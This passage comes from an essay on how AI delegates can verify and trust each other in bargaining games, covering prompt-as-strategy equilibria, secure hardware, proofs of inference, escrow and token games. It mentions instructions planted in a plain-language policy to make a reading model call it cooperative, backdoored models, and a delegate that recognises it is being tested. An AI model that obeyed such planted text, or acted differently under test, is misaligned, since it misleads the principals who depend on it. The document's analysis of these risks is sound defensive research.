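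*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) treats the prompt as the player's strategy. A pair of prompts is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own. Neither model reads the other player's prompt, so mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no more stable than in the ordinary game. Letting the models read each other's prompts could change this only if each model's behaviour depended on the prompt it read.

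A system prompt also tends to reveal what its owner wants and would pay. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much agents learned about each other's preferences, values and costs in three economic settings. When copies of one model dealt with each other, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained from full disclosure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did better with coarse information. When different models dealt with each other, more information sometimes made the outcome worse. Bob therefore can't assume showing Alice his whole prompt will help, even if she means well.

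Plain language has one more weakness compared with code. Bob could add an instruction to his policy for any model reading it to report that the policy is cooperative. If he put the same instruction in a program's comments, Alice could remove it by deleting comments and renaming variables before her model reads the code, but she can't strip all the words from a plain-language policy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's results suggest that stripping a program this way lowers accuracy by only a few points.

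### When the program has to call a model

Code suits games whose moves someone can list in advance. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two moves, and an agent in the foraging task has six. In a negotiation, Alice can write anything. A few lines of code can compare her offer with a price limit, but they can't recognise a threat in a friendly message about her plans for a new advertising campaign.

Alice and Bob could agree on a menu of moves, such as making an offer, accepting one, threatening to burn a stated sum or walking away. Their programs would then stay fully readable. But they would lose any deal the menu doesn't allow, and Alice could still make her threat outside the menu, by email.

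Otherwise, the program has to hand some of the work to a model:

```
AskBot, given the opponent's source code:
    ask model M whether the opponent would cooperate with AskBot
    if M answers yes: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Anyone can read these lines, but what AskBot does depends almost entirely on M. Alice again needs M's weights and settings, and a way to run M faithfully, to predict what AskBot will do. Unlike DupocBot, AskBot cooperates with a defector whenever M wrongly outputs yes.

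The damage is smaller if the model only translates and ordinary code makes the decision. In the three-call scaffold for surrogate goals, a model also makes the final decision. Bob could replace that last call with a fixed rule that gives in when the threatened harm exceeds some amount, and one more line of code could make the rule count each dollar Alice threatens to burn as a dollar spent on advertisements. Alice could then read the code to confirm that the rule treats equal amounts burned or spent the same way. She could also see the amount at which Bob gives in and threaten slightly more, so he might prefer a rule that gives in with a probability that rises with the threatened harm.

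The amounts would still come from a model that reads Alice's message, so she would have to test whether it reports $100 for both kinds of threat, however she words them. But she would no longer need to predict how a model bargains.

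## Can verifiable commitments replace reading the agent?

Alice can read a short rule and work out what it does, but Bob could show her one program and run another. She may want to know that his server is running the delegate he showed her, that a particular message came from that delegate, or that the delegate will respond to her next threat as he promised. Secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and statistical checks can show what is running or where a message came from, though they differ greatly in the resources they need. To secure the promised response to a future threat, she may do better to rely on deposits and contracts that bind Bob's actions, regardless of how his delegate works.

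### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that shields a computation from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the people who run it. Attestation is a signed statement from such hardware about which software it is running. Based on the description in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Bob could use it like this:

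1. He starts his delegate's software inside a protected virtual machine. The hardware encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the server's operator never has.
2. The processor records a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The graphics chip, which does most of the model's arithmetic, supplies a signed report of its own. It releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the signatures check out.
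4. Alice checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the software Bob showed her.

The measurement covers what the machine loads at launch. It doesn't cover weights, prompts or notes that arrive later unless the measured software checks their hashes before using them, so Alice has to read that part of the code.

Attestation adds little overhead. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. According to *OTRO* (2026), Meta, Microsoft and Google are building commercial services on this kind of hardware.

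Alice has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected environment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also notes a trend towards designs that give up resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. That is a problem if the server is in Bob's office, since Alice is worried about Bob. She might insist on a data centre that neither of them controls.

Attested hardware could also provide the sealed environment that DiGiovanni and Clifton wanted for agents that read each other's code. Alice and Bob would both check the attestation before loading their delegates. A CliqueBot could compare hashes there without either side seeing the other's weights.

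### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement is that a particular model produced a particular output. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short fingerprint that ties it to those exact numbers.
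2. After running the model, it rewrites the run as a huge set of equations. A matrix multiplication becomes many small multiplications and additions. Functions that are hard to express this way become look-ups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. It proves that the equations hold. Many of them state that a very long sum has a certain value, and a method called sumcheck reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. Each round includes a random challenge, so a false claim almost certainly fails. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.
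4. The customer checks the finished proof against the fingerprint, without seeing the weights.

Rewriting and proving take far more work than running the model. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a 2,048-token prompt. Proving has since become much faster. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the researchers tested on Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (2026) reports that the test used a version with weights rounded to four bits. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve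 can prove which AI model really answered you*.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and then covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and Alice could check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving uses about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. That is too much computation for every chat message but perhaps not for a contract. If proving ran at the same speed on longer texts, a 100,000-token negotiation would take about 15 minutes to prove.

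Here Alice relies on cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proofs, so she doesn't have to trust a chip maker. FlashProve has two such programs, one written in Lean with a proof that it accepts only valid statements. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them. The program that produces the proofs isn't formally verified, but this is more Bob's problem than Alice's. A mistake in it might leak his secrets, but a sound checker would still reject a false proof.

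Bob has a simpler way to mislead her. If his delegate concedes half the time, he can rerun it until it refuses and send her only that run, with a valid proof. Five runs give him a 97 percent chance of at least one refusal. To stop this, the two sides have to fix the prompt and the random seed beforehand, and the proof has to cover both the model's token probabilities and how the software picks tokens from them.

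### Statistical checks

Someone Alice trusts who has a copy of the model can rerun the conversation and compare the outputs. *DiFR* (2025) does this with a shared random seed, which leaves the provider little freedom over what a correct run can output, and allows for small rounding differences between servers. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished models rounded to four bits from the originals with an AUC above 0.999 (the same measure as for the lie detectors). A version that also compares compressed activations needed two tokens. *TOPLOC*, which also uses activations, detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

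Checks like these are much faster than proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while the new method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the run and almost no time to open parts of it for checking. However, the new method does not provide zkLLM's cryptographic guarantee.

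*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out another weakness of activation fingerprints. They show that a text is consistent with a run of the model, but not that the model generated the text. Bob could write a refusal himself, feed it through the model and send Alice the matching fingerprints.

Alice has the least evidence if she can see only text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the published weights, so substitution does happen. But when *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three tests, none could reliably detect versions of a Gemma and a Mistral model rounded to eight bits. Such a version may well bargain almost exactly like the original, so missing it might do no harm. A planted backdoor is more worrying, because it can leave the answers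 to all ordinary questions unchanged. *DiFR* would have a better chance of catching it because it examines the real conversation, where the reply triggered by the secret signal would differ from the trusted copy's.

| Method | Cost | What Alice has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 4 to 8 percent of throughput on an H100 | The chip maker, the protected environment and whoever can physically reach the server |
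| Proof of inference | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time for Llama 4 Maverick | Cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | Rerunning the conversation | Whoever holds the copy |
| Tests of text alone | Extra queries | That the server treats test queries like real ones |

### Identity without behaviour

Alice can't use any of these methods to learn what the delegate will do next. A backdoored model has a hash like any other, and secure hardware can attest to it too. If Bob proves that the same secret model wrote Monday's and Tuesday's messages, Alice still doesn't know how it would respond to a threat to burn money. Developers want zero-knowledge proofs because such proofs let others verify a model's identity without seeing its weights.

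Verifying a model's identity does make other evidence about it more useful. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI, describes how an auditor or user could check that the running model is the one outsiders evaluated. If someone has modified the model, the evaluation no longer applies. Alice can apply her test results for Monday's delegate to Tuesday's if the check shows that they are the same model.

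Bob could also use zero-knowledge proofs to show what his delegate would say in response to hypothetical threats. These proofs work as well for hypothetical threats as for real ones, and they can keep his prompt hidden. Alice needed about 770 runs of each of the two kinds of threat to compare them to within five percentage points. At 1,024 tokens a run and FlashProve's speed, proving all 1,540 runs would take about four hours on one chip. She would then have solid evidence of how the delegate bargains without seeing its weights. But the proofs would be just as valid if the delegate had recognised that it was being tested.

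### Sending in an inspector

An inspector can look inside on Alice's behalf and tell her only the conclusion. AI developers began to allow something similar in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, but outsiders can examine the material and share reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

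On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Funding is another difficulty, since Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better.

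These inspectors can't do much for Alice yet. They study the risks of a developer's models and its safety practices, whereas she wants to know about one firm's prompt, scaffold and fine-tuning. Bob could hire an inspector to read all of that and certify that nothing in it treats burnt money differently from advertisements. The inspector could publish a hash of the files, and attestation would show that Bob is running what was examined. Alice should still ask who chose the inspector, since one who fails too many delegates may lose work from people like Bob. The inspector would also have only the same imperfect tools as everyone else for examining the weights.

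### Making a breach expensive

Alice could stop trying to predict the delegate and make it costly for Bob to break his word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, defecting always gains a player exactly 1. Suppose both players first hand a deposit D to a third party, who returns it only to players who cooperate. This arrangement is called escrow. Defecting now gains 1 and loses D, so cooperating is the better choice whenever D is more than 1, whatever the other player does and however either delegate reasons. If the third party notices only a share r of defections, the deposit has to satisfy

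rD > 1

With r = 0.4, for example, D must be more than 2.5. The forfeited deposit shouldn't go to the other player, because that player would then gain from a false accusation.

A smart contract can do the third party's job. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and it can hold money and pay it out when its conditions are met. The code is usually public, and neither side can back out if its designers leave no way to change it. But the contract can react only to what is on the blockchain. If Bob has promised not to cut his shop's prices, somebody has to report the prices to the contract, and Alice has to trust that report.

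The scaffold can also bind actions, for example with the line of code that rejects any lower price. Attestation shows that this line is running, and Alice can read it, so in this case she knows both what is running and what it will do. Bob can still switch the server off and change the prices by hand, unless the password for his price list exists only inside the protected machine. He must also be unable to update the software there without Alice noticing.

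All these arrangements depend on someone or something recognising a breach. Breaches of commitments about prices and payments can be recognised, but a delegate can act against a surrogate goal without anyone noticing.

### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements that need only ex post verifiable commitments, which are promises that others can check were kept by observing what happened in the game. Courts and reputations can enforce these promises, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld think that almost any commitment must be checkable in this way for outsiders to enforce it. Nobody has to inspect how a delegate reasons, and the principals can even play the game themselves.

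The simplest such promise is disarmament, in which players give up certain actions. Disarmament alone may not be safe. If Aliceland and Bobbesia ban armies in the Demand Game without telling their delegates to treat a clash as harmful, both will demand the desert, because an unarmed clash is worth 1 and refraining is worth 0. Each country then gets 1, so a country that would otherwise have got the desert to itself, for a payoff of 2, is worse off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that deciding whether a game has a safe disarmament is NP-complete, like the search for a safe set of instructions in the earlier theory.

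Token games offer more. The two players first commit to carry out certain real actions for each possible combination of announcements. They then play a game that consists only of announcements, in which each writes down a move and both reveal their moves at the same time.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper from November 2026 illustrates this with a version of Chicken. Alice can dare or swerve. Bob can dare, swerve or concede (Alice's payoff comes first):

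| | Bob dares | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Alice swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Conceding gives Bob 0, and swerving always gives him more, so by default he never concedes. Yet conceding produces the highest total, 8. The players would like to use this outcome but may not agree on how to share the gain. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each wants at least 5, so they would need a total of at least 10.

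They therefore agree to play a token game and to translate its outcomes as follows:

| Announcements | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 |
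| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game is isomorphic to the original game without the concession, and no payoff is lower. If the players announce what they would otherwise have done, neither can end up worse off, and they don't have to agree on who would have won. In the mixed equilibrium, for example, each player dares one time in six in both games, and each player's average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83.

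When both players in the token game announce "dare", they still collide for real five times in twelve. The clash has to stay bad, or the players would have a reason to dare more often. Oesterheld and Conitzer could make the clash harmless in the Demand Game because the delegates were told to treat it as harmful anyway. Players in a token game pursue their real payoffs, so nobody has to verify an artificial goal, but the proportions between those payoffs have to stay the same.

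The players can make random choices, like the one after a clash, using public random numbers or a cryptographic coin flip, so everyone can check the result afterwards.

### Burning, paying and betting

Giving players more ways to commit makes token games more widely useful. Even promising to burn money can help, again because it can put the payoffs in the right proportion. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's games, an outcome worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second has to become one worth 5 and 0. The players can reach 5 and 5, but that would be too good for the second player and would change how they play. If the second player burns 5, the payoffs become 5 and 0, as required. However, in a two-player game without an ordinary token-game SPI, burning money can make only one of the players better off.

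Payments between players, as in the Chicken example, help much more. They make an SPI possible whenever every outcome the players might reach by default has a total payoff below the game's maximum, and in some other cases. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Adding payments to token games greatly increased how often an SPI existed and how much the players could gain. It also tended to make the choice between SPIs more contentious, since payments let the players divide the gains in many ways.

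The last extension adds an outside bettor. Without Bob's option to concede, every outcome except a collision has a total payoff of 6, so payments between the players can't help. The players can instead commit to swerve whatever they announce. If both announce "dare", each pays 12 to the holder of a security, which leaves each with 3 − 12 = −9, the same as in a collision. The security therefore pays 24 if both announce "dare" and nothing otherwise. The players sell it to the bettor in advance and split the price.

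If each player dares one time in six, the security pays out once in 36 games on average, so it is worth 24/36, or two thirds. The players' combined average payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, and they never collide. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this the reverse of an insurance contract, because the players receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out when things go badly.

The same scheme works in the Demand Game. The three outcomes without a war already have the highest total, 2, so neither an ordinary token game nor payments between the countries can safely improve on the default. A security that pays 8 when both countries announce an armed demand would be worth 0.5 if each country announces one a quarter of the time. Each country's average payoff would then rise from 0.75 to 1, the same gain as from the modified instructions, but nobody would have to check a delegate's preferences.

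Selling a security could affect how the players behave, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld add some conditions. The players mustn't make other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to make a clash more likely and so raise the price. The price stays hidden in escrow until they have played, because they might infer from it what the bettor expects. The bettor also mustn't be able to influence the players, which could be hard to ensure because the bettor earns 24 if they both dare.

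### What the players still have to do

Like Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, this one requires isomorphic play. The token version of Chicken halves all the differences between payoffs, and the language models in Han and colleagues' experiment changed their play when only the size of the payoffs changed. Some change in Bob's play would not hurt Alice. If she dares, she expects 5 − 14y by default, where y is the probability that Bob dares, and 5 − 7z in the token game, where z is his new probability. She is therefore worse off only if Bob dares more than twice as often in the token game. She can also announce "swerve", which guarantees her at least 3, more than the 2.67 she would get in the mixed equilibrium by default.

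A delegate that plays dominated actions is a bigger problem, because the argument assumes that Bob would never concede by default. Some of the models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested gave in to pointless threats. A delegate like that might concede to Alice by default, giving her 8. The token game gives her at most 5, so in that case it would make her worse off.

The transfers must also be enforceable. After Bob concedes, Alice has 8 and may prefer not to pay him, so she should put the money in escrow beforehand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players can transfer payoffs without loss and in unlimited amounts. This assumption is roughly right for two firms arguing over money, but much less so if the payoffs are lives or territory.

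Someone, normally Bob's firm, also has to sign the agreement and supply the deposit. The delegate then only has to choose an announcement.

### Two claims to 60 percent

Better commitment technology can also make conflict more likely. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent before either can check on the other.

The escrow that produced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also produce this disaster. Say the resource is worth 100 and a conflict leaves both sides with nothing. To make its claim credible, each side puts up a deposit of 50, which it forfeits if it accepts less than 60. A side that gives way then gets 40 but loses 50, for a total of −10, while holding out gives it 0. Both hold out, even though either would have taken the 40 without the deposit.

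The risk depends on how long verification takes. If each side commits to its demand at a random moment during the same day, and verification takes an hour, there is an 8 percent chance that both commit before seeing the other's commitment. With a delay of six hours, the chance is 44 percent. In practice the moments wouldn't be random, because whoever commits first can expect the other side to settle for 40. Both sides therefore have a reason to hurry, which makes a collision more likely. Faster verification helps, but to the extent that it also makes commitments easier to trust, it gives each side more reason to hurry.

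A shared registry could refuse any claim that conflicts with an earlier one. This would prevent the collision but give the larger share to whoever registered first. Alternatively, each side could promise to back down if the claims collide, but then an opponent who made no such promise could take the 60 percent.

The parties could avoid both problems with a renegotiation clause, which would leave each claim at 60 percent but make the conflict less harmful. They have to include the clause from the start, though, because they won't be able to amend their contracts after discovering that their demands total 120 percent.
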